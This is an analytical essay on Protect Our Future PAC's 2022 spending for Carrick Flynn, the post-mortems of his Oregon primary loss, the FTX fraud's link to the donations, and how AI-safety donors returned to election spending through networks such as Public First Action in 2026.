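# Lessons from Protect Our Future PAC for later AI-safety-linked political spending

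## What Protect Our Future spent, and why Carrick Flynn lost

Protect Our Future was a political committee that spent heavily in the 2022 Democratic congressional primaries. Its stated aim was to prevent pandemics. Nearly all of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. The committee spent more than $10 million promoting one first-time candidate, Carrick Flynn, who lost the primary in Oregon's 6th congressional district to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, by about two votes to one. Donors who worry about long-term risks, including those from artificial intelligence, have argued about what his defeat means ever since.

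Flynn and Bankman-Fried both belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good, and try to act on what they find. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and many longtermists work on pandemics and AI risk for that reason. Flynn had worked on both. He grew up poor in rural Oregon, earned a law degree at Yale, spent years in international development and helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford before turning to pandemic preparedness.

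Donors can influence a US federal election in two main ways. They can give directly to a candidate's campaign, which in 2022 could accept at most $2,900 per person for the primary and the same again for the general election, and had to disclose the donations. They can also give to a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Federal records list the advertising and canvassing it buys as "independent expenditures". FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* explains that Protect Our Future was technically a hybrid PAC, which may also keep a separate, capped account for gifts to candidates. It had made no such gifts by the summer of 2022, so in practice it was a super PAC.

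### Who paid, and for whom

The PAC registered in January 2022. Its president, Michael Sadowsky, had worked for Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group run by Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe. The Hill's *Mystery PAC backed by crypto billionaire wants to stop next COVID* cited people who knew the family as saying that Gabe had driven the PAC's mission. The PAC's spokesman argued that if a handful of members of Congress treated pandemic prevention as their own issue, legislation would become more likely, especially funding for President Biden's pandemic plan.

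Sam Bankman-Fried gave the PAC $27 million in four gifts between February and June 2022, of $9 million, $4 million, $10 million and $4 million, according to OpenSecrets' *Bankman-Fried, Sam*. FactCheck.org's figure of $23 million leaves out the June gift. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, gave another $1 million, so two men from FTX supplied about 98% of the PAC's money.

Published totals for Protect Our Future's spending range from about $24 million to about $28 million because some count only independent expenditures and others count all disbursements. Protect Our Future PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), lists $24.25 million in independent expenditures and $3.9 million in other disbursements for the year up to 28 November. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac* gives a total of $28.2 million through the end of December.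 The $3.9 million paid for such things as polling, consultants and transfers to other committees, including about $1.27 million to the PAC's own New York committee in June, according to Protect Our Future PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022) for that month. The $24.2 million in independent expenditures is the figure to use for what the PAC itself spent on persuading voters in congressional races.

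That money supported 18 candidates, all Democrats running for the House. The totals below for the ten largest beneficiaries are sums of the itemised entries in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*.

| Candidate | District | Spent in support | Primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Flynn | Oregon 6 | $10.5 million | Lost |
| Lucy McBath | Georgia 7 | $1.9 million | Won |
| Jasmine Crockett | Texas 30 | $1.4 million | Won |
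| Adam Hollier | Michigan 13 | $1.1 million | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee | North Carolina 4 | $1.0 million | Won |
| Shontel Brown | Ohio 11 | $1.0 million | Won |
| Robert Garcia | California 42 | $1.0 million | Won |
| Morgan McGarvey | Kentucky 3 | $1.0 million | Won |
| Maxwell Frost | Florida 10 | $1.0 million | Won |
| Joshua Lafazan | New York 3 | $0.7 million | Lost |

The other eight, who had about half a million dollars or less each, all got through their primaries. Even The Post Millennial's hostile *FTX funneled 27 million to these Democrat candidates before it imploded* found only two losers besides Flynn. Overall, 15 of the PAC's 18 candidates advanced, so "failure" describes the Oregon race much better than the PAC's whole record.

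It is unclear how much credit the PAC deserves for the 15 wins, because the win rate cannot separate the effect of its money from its skill at picking candidates who were already likely to win. Brown and McBath already sat in Congress, although McBath had to beat another sitting member. Crockett, Foushee and McGarvey were state legislators. Jesús García of Illinois, for whom the PAC spent $200,000, had no primary opponent, and The Block's *Win some, lose some* (2022) pointed out that he was not the only endorsed candidate to advance by default. Flynn, by contrast, was a long shot, and he received more than five times as much as any other candidate.

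### The Oregon campaign

Oregon gained its 6th district after the 2020 census, so there was no incumbent, and nine Democrats entered the primary of 17 May 2022. At first, Flynn's money came from direct donations. The main appeal for them was *The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led biosecurity grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote it in a personal capacity. He argued that because the law caps donations, a rich funder could not make up the shortfall, so for once small donors mattered.

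He estimated that if the campaign reached its $1 million target at once, Flynn would save about 250 hours of calling donors, which might raise his chance of winning by 2 percentage points. The donations would then be worthwhile if a Flynn victory was worth more than $50 million. He calculated that even a 1-in-500 chance of eventually getting something like Biden's $65 billion plan through Congress was worth more than $100 million of pandemic spending in expectation. The arithmetic is correct, but the 2 points were a guess, and he assumed that the campaign was short of money, which was no longer a good description once a super PAC began spending millions.

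Readers disagreed about Flynn's chances from the start. One, a self-described elections junkie, warned under the post that an unknown with no government experience was quite unlikely to beat candidates with name recognition and endorsements from state officials. Supporters put his chances at anywhere from 20% to 50%. The campaign still raised money quickly, reporting $430,000 in its first ten days, and individual effective altruists gave it an estimated $900,000 in all. Carol Greenough, a Democratic Party official in the district who became the campaign's most detailed critic, later counted some 450 contributions from outside Oregon, which would total $900,000 at an average of $2,000 each.

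Protect Our Future bought its first advertisements for Flynn on 22 February, nearly three months before the vote, and hardly paused after that. Two more groups joined in April. House Majority PAC, which is close to the party's House leadership, announced about $1 million for him, although it normally saves its money for races against Republicans. Days earlier, on 4 April, Bankman-Fried had given it $6 million. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. Justice Unites Us presented itself as a PAC for Asian American and Pacific Islander politics, but it spent $846,000, all of it on Flynn, who is white.

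Voters could not learn who had paid for that until after the primary, because Justice Unites Us began spending late enough that it did not have to name its donor before 20 May. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) established that the sole donor was Protect Our Future. The group's filing first named a health care charity that knew nothing of the gift, and the group corrected what it called a typo only after the newspaper asked. Outside spending in Flynn's favour, counting all three groups, came to about $12.3 million.

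In the last week, Protect Our Future began attacking Salinas, spending $935,705 on advertisements and mailings against her between 11 and 14 May. She was the only Democrat it attacked that year. Salinas told The Hill that an out-of-state billionaire was propping up "a phantom candidate", and her rivals had been making similar complaints for weeks. KLCC (2022), a local public radio station, reported their objection that outsiders were promoting an unknown over four women with more experience in government. On election night, KGW (2022), a Portland television station, reported Salinas at 38% and Flynn second at 19.1%. The ratio between them was about the same in the final count.

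### Explanations of the defeat

The first long post-mortem appeared on the EA Forum within hours. In *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid* (2022), Daniel Eth, a researcher in the movement and a donor to the campaign, drew seven lessons. He generally thought Flynn had lost for reasons a better-prepared candidate could avoid.

Three of the seven concern Flynn's standing in the district. He had never held office, so voters had no record to judge him by and local politicians had no reason to vouch for him. Eth thought this matters most for a candidate backed by a super PAC, because people will question his motives anyway. People also treated Flynn as an outsider. He was the only candidate who had clearly grown up in the area, but he had moved back only in 2020, while rivals born elsewhere had spent years in Oregon politics. Finally, he had voted in only two of the previous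 30 elections. He had lived abroad for much of that time, but that explanation is a weak reply to an attack. Eth advised anyone who might ever run for office to vote in every election.

Opponents and a local newspaper cast Flynn as a tool of the cryptocurrency industry, though Flynn seemed to care little about it either way. Eth judged the label a bigger liability than he had expected, but he thought EA itself had done no harm. Flynn was publicly vegan, had worked in six African and Asian countries for people who were not Americans, and had published on superintelligent AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but his opponents used none of this against him. Two national articles about his ties to the movement were mostly friendly. Eth also concluded that bad press for a candidate need not spread to the movement. He was right to limit this claim to a single Democratic primary in 2022, because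 opponents had simpler things to attack and FTX was still a success.

Eth argued that inexperience hurt Flynn more than the amount spent on him, by comparing him with the PAC's other candidates, who had faced the same attack. In Georgia, the campaign of McBath's opponent said that a cryptocurrency billionaire was bankrolling her, and she won easily. Eth added that people's reactions hardly scale with large numbers, so $10 million should not anger them much more than $2 million. This is doubtful, because voters see the advertisements rather than the total spent, and Greenough recalled up to three for Flynn in a single hour of television. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of inexperience from that of money, since Flynn differed from the others in both. A record in office was not enough by itself, since Hollier had been a state senator and Lafazan a county legislator, and both lost.

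Eth's first and most optimistic lesson was that effective altruists can compete seriously for open seats. He guessed that more than 30% of those in America would have a decent chance of reaching Congress, say above 20%, if they devoted themselves to a local community and practised the necessary skills. In his last lesson, he warned about the movement's own reasoning. Late in the campaign, supporters had cited betting odds of about 50% each for Flynn and Salinas as a sign that the race was close and that small efforts might change the result. The odds showed only that the result was uncertain, not that the vote would be close, and Eth thought the same people would have seen this in any other context. Oliver Habryka, a prominent member of the community, had raised a related worry in February, in a comment on Snyder-Beattie's appeal. He expected that anyone who criticised Flynn in public would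 suffer socially, so readers would see the favourable evidence and little else. Others in the thread thought this unfair, but agreed that people should be careful what they wrote, since local reporters might pick it up.

Greenough, who led a Democratic house district in the area and chaired a local group that had hosted Flynn at a forum, replied to Eth. Her main criticism was that Flynn "remained an enigma to the voters" despite more advertising than she had ever seen. His website credited him with directing a billion dollars to health programmes, and people asked her how he had done that, and with whom. On abortion, he promised to defend women's rights but did not say how. Salinas, in her third term, could point to work on health care, the environment and gun safety, and her father had gained citizenship through two tours of duty in Vietnam. Greenough was surprised that Flynn's backers had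 ignored the warning in public FEC records, which showed fewer than ten donations to him from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas.

She also disputed that second place was a good sign. Flynn could finish second with 19% because the vote was split nine ways, and she thought he would have lost by more in a smaller field. Her reading seems the better one. Name recognition on that scale will win some votes for almost anyone, and Eth's estimate of what other effective altruists could achieve relies heavily on one candidate who finished 19 points behind.

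Her best-known figure, that Flynn's votes cost $1,200 each, is too high. He received about 13,000 votes in the official count, so Protect Our Future spent about $800 per vote supporting him. Adding the money spent attacking Salinas and the other two PACs' spending raises the figure to roughly $1,000, and including effective altruists' direct donations still leaves it below $1,200. She may have divided by an incomplete early count.

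The attack advertisements troubled Greenough for a different reason. She argued that they damaged the eventual nominee and made government look corrupt, when Flynn's backers needed government to act on pandemics. She did not claim that they cost Flynn the race, which he was probably losing by then. They also used up other people's money. She had given more than ever before so that Salinas could afford to respond, and had little left to give in the autumn, when Salinas faced a well-funded Republican. Greenough called the advertisements clearly false. A reader of the forum then traced the sources for one that described Salinas as a drug company lobbyist. The article cited on screen was about her lobbying for public employee unions, but Salinas did have a pharmacy benefits company among her eleven clients in 2014, and it gave her campaign $250 in 2018. The reader called the advertisement "very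 misleading", which is more accurate than "false". Several effective altruists in the discussion said they wanted nothing to do with such methods.

### Whether money buys primary votes

In a general election, most people vote for their party and advertising moves few of them. Primary voters can't choose by party, and an unknown candidate has the most to gain from becoming known. The political scientist Adam Bonica found in 2017 that early fundraising strongly predicted who would win contested primaries. He argued that early money keeps a candidate from dropping out and attracts professional political organisations, which bring further support. One of Flynn's supporters had made much the same case in February, arguing that a newcomer to Oregon politics needed to raise a great deal to get local figures to take him seriously. But Bonica acknowledged that donors like to back winners, so early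 money may reflect a candidate's strength rather than add to it.

Flynn's campaign comes unusually close to separating the two, because his money came from people who had chosen him for his priorities rather than his standing in Oregon. The money also came early. According to ProPublica's entries, Protect Our Future had spent $4.8 million on him by the end of March, nearly half of its eventual total for him, and it spent another $3.8 million in April and $1.9 million in May. Local support did not follow. House Majority PAC was the one large organisation that came over to him, and its intervention made matters worse, because nearly all the other candidates denounced it and held a joint press conference against it.

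Diminishing returns are the more likely explanation for why later advertising helped Flynn so little. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued this in the comments under Eth's post. In his view, Flynn was unlucky that BOLD PAC, the super PAC of Hispanic House Democrats, saw Salinas as its only good chance that year to add a member and spent more than $1 million on her. Protect Our Future could outspend BOLD PAC many times over, but Salinas now had enough money to make herself known, and beyond that point extra money on Flynn's side bought very little. Yglesias thought the heavy advertising might have worked against an opponent with no such backer. He concluded that effective altruists should support more candidates in more races, with less super PAC money for each.

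A commenter with local knowledge replied that he had the order of events backwards. House Majority PAC first spent on Flynn on 12 April. BOLD PAC first spent on 21 April, after the other candidates' protest, so its spending looked like a response. It was also unlikely that late spending of about a tenth of all the outside money had turned a Flynn victory into a two-to-one defeat. Another reader objected that this was hindsight, since a poll on 5 May had Salinas at 18% and Flynn at 14%.

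That poll supports the critics more than it supports Yglesias. By then Protect Our Future had spent about $10 million on Flynn over ten weeks, and 14% of voters supported him. Between the poll and the count he gained about five points and Salinas gained twenty. It is one poll, with most voters undecided or backing other candidates, and it cannot show whether they moved to Salinas because of BOLD PAC's advertisements, her endorsements or their irritation with Flynn's backers. But these voters had already heard a great deal about Flynn, and few of them chose him. If BOLD PAC stepped in because of the money behind Flynn, then its spending was more a result of the strategy than bad luck, and donors should expect a similar response in future races.

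Greenough doubted that the campaign had been the right approach. In her experience, a freshman member of Congress can do little, and someone who has become a reliable source of information achieves more by spending time with committee chairs. She thought the 450 donors from outside Oregon would have done more for pandemic preparedness by putting the same money into winning over Salinas. One effective altruist doubted that this would have made as much difference. Another asked for evidence that lobbying works better than electing an ally, and Greenough could offer only her own years of doing both. Flynn gave Salinas the maximum $2,900 for the general election, which she won. Before the election, Greenough had asked Salinas about pandemic prevention, and Salinas said she would welcome advice on legislation from Flynn or other experts.

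## Damage to reputation and the turn to quieter policy work

After the Oregon race, effective altruists had to answer the complaint that Bankman-Fried, a billionaire, had tried to buy a seat in Congress. Any very large donor can expect to hear this. Six months later, people were asking whose money he had spent. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after the midterm elections, and prosecutors soon charged Bankman-Fried with stealing his customers' deposits.

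### The fraud and the donations

Many customers who sent dollars to FTX were paying into bank accounts controlled by Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. He also had FTX's code changed so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited sums from the exchange. In 2023 a jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) lists political contributions to both parties among the things he bought with customers' funds. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, and its judges wrote that he had used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank" (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

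None of the seven counts was a campaign-finance offence. Prosecutors had alleged in February 2023 that an internal Alameda spreadsheet recorded over $100 million in political contributions, although federal election records showed none from Alameda (Fortune, 2023). They later dropped the campaign-finance charge but revived its allegations in a new indictment that August, Blockworks reported in *New indictment alleges Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $100M to politicians*.

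Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions. In *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, described how Salame, Bankman-Fried and Nishad Singh gave more than $100 million to politicians before the 2022 midterms. Alameda sent money to the men's personal accounts and recorded the transfers as loans or expenses, and the men then donated it in their own names. Salame was the public face of the Republican donations because Bankman-Fried did not want his name attached to them. Prosecutors counted over 300 unlawful contributions and wrote that at least some of the money had been stolen from customers. The judge sentenced Salame to 90 months in prison, more than the five to seven years prosecutors had asked for.

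Bankman-Fried and Singh gave to Protect Our Future during the period the memorandum covers, so customers' deposits probably paid for at least part of Flynn's advertising. This is an inference from the dates and the donors, not a court's finding about the PAC. Prosecutors were more specific about Guarding Against Pandemics, Gabe Bankman-Fried's group. They wrote, in a passage HackerNoon republished, that Sam Bankman-Fried's gifts to the group came from customers' funds routed through Alameda, and called this "charity with other people's money".

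Prosecutors also wrote in the memorandum that the donors wanted laws favourable to FTX as well as laws on other causes they cared about. Flynn may have had no interest in cryptocurrency, but Oregon voters who suspected his main backer of mixed motives were not being unreasonable.

Recovering the donations took years. *FTX sends confidential letters to politicians, tells them to pay back $93M* (Schwartz, 2023) reports that the managers of the bankrupt FTX wrote to politicians and committees in February 2023 asking for the money back. By December 2024 they had recovered $14.5 million, according to The Defiant's *FTX Debtors Retrieve $14.5M of Political Donations*. That total seems to include promises, since it counts $3 million from Senate Majority PAC. NOTUS's *Political Committees Are Still Forfeiting Crypto Kingpins' Tainted Contributions* reports that the PAC had paid only $2 million by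 June 2026. House Majority PAC gave up $6 million in November 2024, the same amount Bankman-Fried had given it days before it backed Flynn. Two other large Democratic super PACs, Future Forward and Women Vote, refunded more than $4.4 million in February 2025, only after the Justice Department pressed them, according to Sludge (2025).

Protect Our Future is not among the committees that NOTUS found making repayments, and it had already spent nearly everything it raised. Other groups that had taken FTX money were still paying it back during the 2026 campaign. A campaign or committee can do little to check how a rich supporter made their money, and it may have to repay a gift years after spending it. Donors drawing lessons from Flynn's defeat had not considered this risk.

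Eth had written in *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* that the downsides of seeking seats "likely aren't catastrophic" if future candidates showed the movement's best qualities, as he thought Flynn had. The larger danger turned out to be the donor, whose conduct a candidate's good behaviour could not offset. By 2024 federal prosecutors were writing that Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees had "purported to follow the philosophy of effective altruism", which put EA's name in one of the largest fraud cases in American history. It is much harder to say how many voters noticed. A commenter on Eth's piece, who seems to have worked with Guarding Against Pandemics, had come closer to predicting the damage. The commenter thought wasting money was a smaller risk than losing the ability to make claims that people would trust.

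### The argument over seeking office

Some effective altruists wanted to stop running candidates well before FTX failed. In July 2022, a forum member using the name iamasockpuppet argued in *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* that winning would do little good and might do harm. Nearly everyone else had been discussing how to win next time.

The first part of the case was that Flynn could have done little in Congress. Forecasters gave Republicans an 87% chance of taking the House that November, which they did, so he would have begun in the minority. Democrats had controlled the House throughout Biden's term so far without funding the pandemic plan, and the most likely obstacle was the Senate filibuster, which he could not have influenced. Of the 101 new representatives in the last full Congress, 14 had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. Party leaders increasingly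 bypassed committees and blocked amendments from the floor, and committee posts went by seniority. The writer pointed out that even the Tea Party and the left-wing "Squad", with far more popular support than EA, had failed to achieve their central goals.

The writer's more original argument was that a group of EA politicians would in practice become a faction of the Democratic Party. Members of Congress vote on everything, not just on pandemics or AI. Only about 3% of effective altruists identified as right-wing, and nearly all effective altruists lived in districts where only a Democrat could win. Such a faction would put off Republicans, whose votes most legislation needs. It would also give rival candidates a reason to look for ways to attack EA, when the movement's main political advantage was that nobody opposed it. The writer rejected Eth's reading of Oregon on this point, arguing that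 opponents had left EA alone there because cryptocurrency was "a softer target". In the comments, the writer predicted that advertisements attacking EA would follow if the movement kept running candidates. That prediction looks better after the 2026 mailer that used Bankman-Fried's name.

The alternative was to influence whoever already held office. Effective altruists had money and many skilled researchers and writers, which they could offer to both parties. Guarding Against Pandemics had already endorsed five sitting Republicans. Lobbying an election's winner also avoided making an enemy of that person, whereas Flynn's backers had attacked the woman who went on to hold the seat.

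Several commenters distinguished the movement from its members, arguing that an individual effective altruist could be an ordinary politician and loyal party member who prioritized pandemics or AI on the rare occasions when they came up. The writer answered that this did not describe Flynn, whom the national press had presented as EA's candidate. Others thought the post was too impatient, since sitting members of Congress usually win re-election and gain seniority, and may need to serve a powerless first term to have influence ten years later. This is a good answer on pandemics, which will still be a danger in the 2030s, but a weaker one for donors who expect the important decisions about AI within a few years.

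The hardest disagreement was over whether a cause needs its own member of Congress. One commenter said it plainly does, because interest groups compete for politicians' attention and, when the majority is narrow, a devoted legislator can make their vote conditional on something like AI safety funding. The commenter's example was "pork", the spending on local projects that members slip into large bills. The writer thought pork supported the opposite conclusion, since the groups that benefit from it rarely hold office. They then disagreed about whether pork starts with the groups or with the legislators, and neither had evidence that settled it for a cause like pandemic prevention. The commenter later conceded that they had been too dismissive of the risk of association with Democrats.

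A reader who had grown up around politics would not have given financial support. The reader argued that anyone who publicly funds a candidate shares responsibility for all of that candidate's votes, and doubted that anyone could estimate the return on such a donation with the rigour effective altruists normally expect.

The writer said the argument held only while voters and politicians cared little about EA's causes and did not link them to either party. In 2022 that was true of AI. The writer could think of only one political figure, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had seriously engaged with the idea of human-level AI. Once well-funded groups began fighting elections over AI regulation, staying out of elections could no longer keep the issue free of opponents.

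### Policy work from 2023 to 2025

The writer also complained that nobody discussing the Oregon race had suggested joining congressional staffs. Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was already paying people to do that kind of work. It launched a technology policy fellowship in 2021, and in 2022 it gave nearly $3 million to help start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

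The foundation also funded research institutions directly. In 2019 it gave $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Flynn worked before he ran for Congress. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a long-established think tank, for work on AI and biosecurity.

Other groups wrote bills and lobbied for them. The Center for AI Policy, founded in 2023, published a model federal law in 2024 that would have required permits for the most dangerous AI systems. In California, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it in September 2024 after a fight that was loud and public, unlike the quieter work of the fellowships. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored a narrower transparency bill, SB 53, which became law a year later.

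In October 2023 Politico presented the fellowships as hidden influence, reporting that Open Philanthropy's money was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington, some of them in Senate offices working on AI legislation. Critics told the paper that a network with ties to leading AI companies was drawing Congress towards speculative dangers and away from harms AI was already causing. Horizon replied that it did not push its fellows towards particular policies, and Open Philanthropy said that Horizon ran the programme independently. These replies address the charge that a billionaire was instructing staff, but not the milder charge that whoever funds a programme helps to decide which kinds of expert Congress hears from. Donors who had hoped to escape the complaint about rich outsiders by leaving elections still faced it. They were more exposed in one respect, because voters could reject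 Flynn but had no vote on the fellowships.

### What caused the retreat from elections

The loss in Oregon does not seem to have caused a move of donors' money into policy, because the policy work was already under way. Before Flynn lost, Politico Magazine had described a growing network of effective altruists in Washington policy jobs, and the Georgetown centre was three years old. The election money and the policy money also came largely from different people. Neither Bankman-Fried nor Singh could give any more after November 2022, so spending on elections would have collapsed even if every other donor had thought the Flynn campaign a success. Open Philanthropy continued to fund policy work, as it had before.

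The bankruptcy therefore explains why the largest sums disappeared, but not why other wealthy donors failed to replace them for three years. Those donors may have feared association with Bankman-Fried or believed that lobbying works better. ChatGPT's release in the same month as the bankruptcy is another plausible reason, since officials suddenly wanted advice on AI and groups that could offer it had an obvious use for money. Few funders have explained their choices in public, so it isn't possible to say how much each reason mattered.

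Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing effective altruist donor, is an exception. He and his wife made their first political donation since college when they gave to Flynn in 2022. In a June 2026 account that does not mention FTX, he wrote that Flynn had lost "not for lack of funding", and that his own main lesson was to find out early whether a candidate appeals to voters, for example by checking whether local people have elected that person before. He would have donated again for the right candidate, but over the next few years he came across nobody compelling enough and was too busy to look for one.

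This is one donor's recollection four years later, and he has since resumed giving. Donors who stopped for good may have had other reasons. But small donors like Kaufman could easily have stopped without deciding to, because nobody was bringing them candidates. In the autumn of 2025, Kaufman's friends began discussing political donations again, and he met Eric Neyman, who was organising a group to compare candidates by their likely effect on the long-term future. Kaufman read Neyman's analysis of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, spoke briefly with Bores, and donated. He was glad that voters had already elected Bores once.

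He later gave to several others, mostly Democrats, and decided to make political donations his main form of giving. He reasoned, much as Flynn's supporters had, that the cap on direct donations makes small donors unusually useful. He added that most charitable money cannot legally go to candidates. He found the change "kind of depressing" because the money would so clearly have helped very poor people.

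## How AI safety donors returned to elections

In August 2025, a group of AI investors and executives announced that they would spend more than $100 million on elections. Soon after, Kaufman's friends began talking about political donations again. AI regulation now had rich opponents who planned to campaign against its supporters whether or not effective altruists ran for office.

One small group, Americans for AI Safety, had moved earlier. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant, launched it in March 2024. Beall told VentureBeat that it was, to his knowledge, the first AI safety super PAC. He said he hoped to raise millions for a national campaign to educate voters about AI, which is almost the opposite of the method the industry chose.

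### Fairshake's method

That method came from Fairshake, a super PAC network that cryptocurrency companies and investors built for the 2024 elections. It spent about $135 million, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. A person familiar with its approach said it would help pro-crypto politicians, but "if you are anti we will tear you apart". Many of its advertisements didn't mention cryptocurrency and instead praised or attacked a candidate over issues voters already cared about, such as health care or inflation.

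The advertisements could influence politicians without changing anyone's mind about cryptocurrency. A politician who sees a colleague lose after opposing the industry learns that doing so may end a career, while supporting it carries little political risk because few voters think about the issue. Spending in a handful of races can therefore influence members of Congress who never face an advertisement. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, describes a strategy that combines donations to safe incumbents and both sides of close races with huge spending against a few prominent opponents. Very few donors supplied the money. The investor Marc Andreessen alone gave at least $40 million, about twice what Alexander counts for the entire real estate industry.

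Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. According to The Argument, a political magazine, both efforts succeeded and probably made other candidates hesitate to oppose the industry. Porter and Brown might have lost anyway, but the threat works as long as politicians believe the money was decisive.

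Protect Our Future had a harder task than Fairshake. It wanted particular allies in Congress, and in Oregon that meant getting Flynn, an unknown candidate, elected. Fairshake could back candidates who were going to win anyway and attack only a few opponents. Flynn's defeat was therefore weak evidence about whether Fairshake's approach would work for AI.

### Leading the Future

The investors and executives called their network Leading the Future. Its launch statement, published in Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), names as supporters the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The network's two leaders are Josh Vlasto, who had been Fairshake's spokesman, and Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican consulting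 firm. By April 2026 it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. It works in Democratic races through Think Big and in Republican ones through American Mission.

Leading the Future says it wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and to have a single national framework instead of different rules in every state. The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network* reported that Vlasto and Moffatt said the goal was "sensible guardrails" rather than deregulation. The group's opponents say it fights all regulation and only claims to want a federal standard.

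Its backers' record gives that suspicion some support. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year ban on new state AI laws (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*). The House passed the ban, but the Senate removed it weeks before Leading the Future began. Such a ban would stop states from passing new AI laws without requiring Congress to pass any of its own.

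### Public First Action

Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, set up the main opposition, Public First Action, in late 2025. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of advocacy nonprofit that can do some election work and generally does not have to name its donors. It has ties to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC raises money for both. In effect, the organisation offers politicians protection against Fairshake's method. Carson said its fundraising showed that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

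Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that "vast resources" had gone to political groups opposed to AI safeguards and that there were few organised efforts on the other side. By June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and stated that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026). The restriction keeps the company's money out of campaign advertising, but having $40 million for public education makes it easier for the nonprofit to spend its other money on elections.

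The new network differs from Protect Our Future in several ways that look like lessons learned. Its spending figures cover the 2026 primaries and come from Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on a site that tracks political money from technology companies.

| | Protect Our Future, 2022 | Public First network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Two men from FTX gave about 98% | Anthropic, its employees, other individuals and unnamed donors to the nonprofit |
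| Parties | Democrats only | Both, with about two-thirds of spending in support of Democrats |
| Candidates | 18, of whom Flynn, a newcomer to politics, received 43% of the money | 14 races, with 56% of the money supporting Alex Bores, a sitting state legislator |
| Disclosure | Named nearly all its donors | The super PACs name theirs, but the nonprofit need not |

The choices in the right-hand column were not necessarily corrections of those in the left. Carson and Stewart presented their network as an answer to Leading the Future, and its basic design, with one super PAC for each party, is also that of Leading the Future and Fairshake. They could have copied a successful model without considering Oregon. Donors have described similar motives. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave Public First's super PACs $500,000, told a reporter that he wanted to counteract the industry's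 spending and that Leading the Future "motivated me in particular".

The funders have changed, but the extent of the change is hard to measure. Anthropic itself gave at most a quarter of the $80 million, so the public figures don't support Citation Needed's description of the network as funded chiefly by the company. However, Citation Needed also lists almost $3.2 million in personal gifts to the super PACs from six Anthropic employees, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and nobody outside the nonprofit can say how much of the rest came from their colleagues. A network that drew heavily on one company's staff would still be exposed to trouble at that company, as Protect Our Future was.

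It also faces a version of the old suspicion about motives. Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, sees the two networks as competitors "trying to yank the regulatory environment in their direction". Anthropic denies that the policies are for its own benefit, pointing out that they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. The policies could bring that scrutiny and still benefit Anthropic, since a rule that burdens a company can burden its rivals more.

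The row on candidates is the most surprising. Public First backed a candidate with a record in office, which was Eth's main recommendation after Oregon, but it concentrated its money on one primary even more than Bankman-Fried had.

### The dispute over hidden donors

The safety side is plainly less open about its donors than it was in 2022. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by spring 2026. Anthropic, the only donor it had named, had ruled out election spending, so all of that money must have come from donors whom voters could not identify. Leading the Future's super PAC, by contrast, named every donor. The article called this ironic because Public First Action's first demand of AI companies is transparency.

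Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Its spokesman said that the group was amplifying the public's wish for safeguards "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy", but did not address the complaint. Cohen, who had given openly, responded to it by saying that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard".

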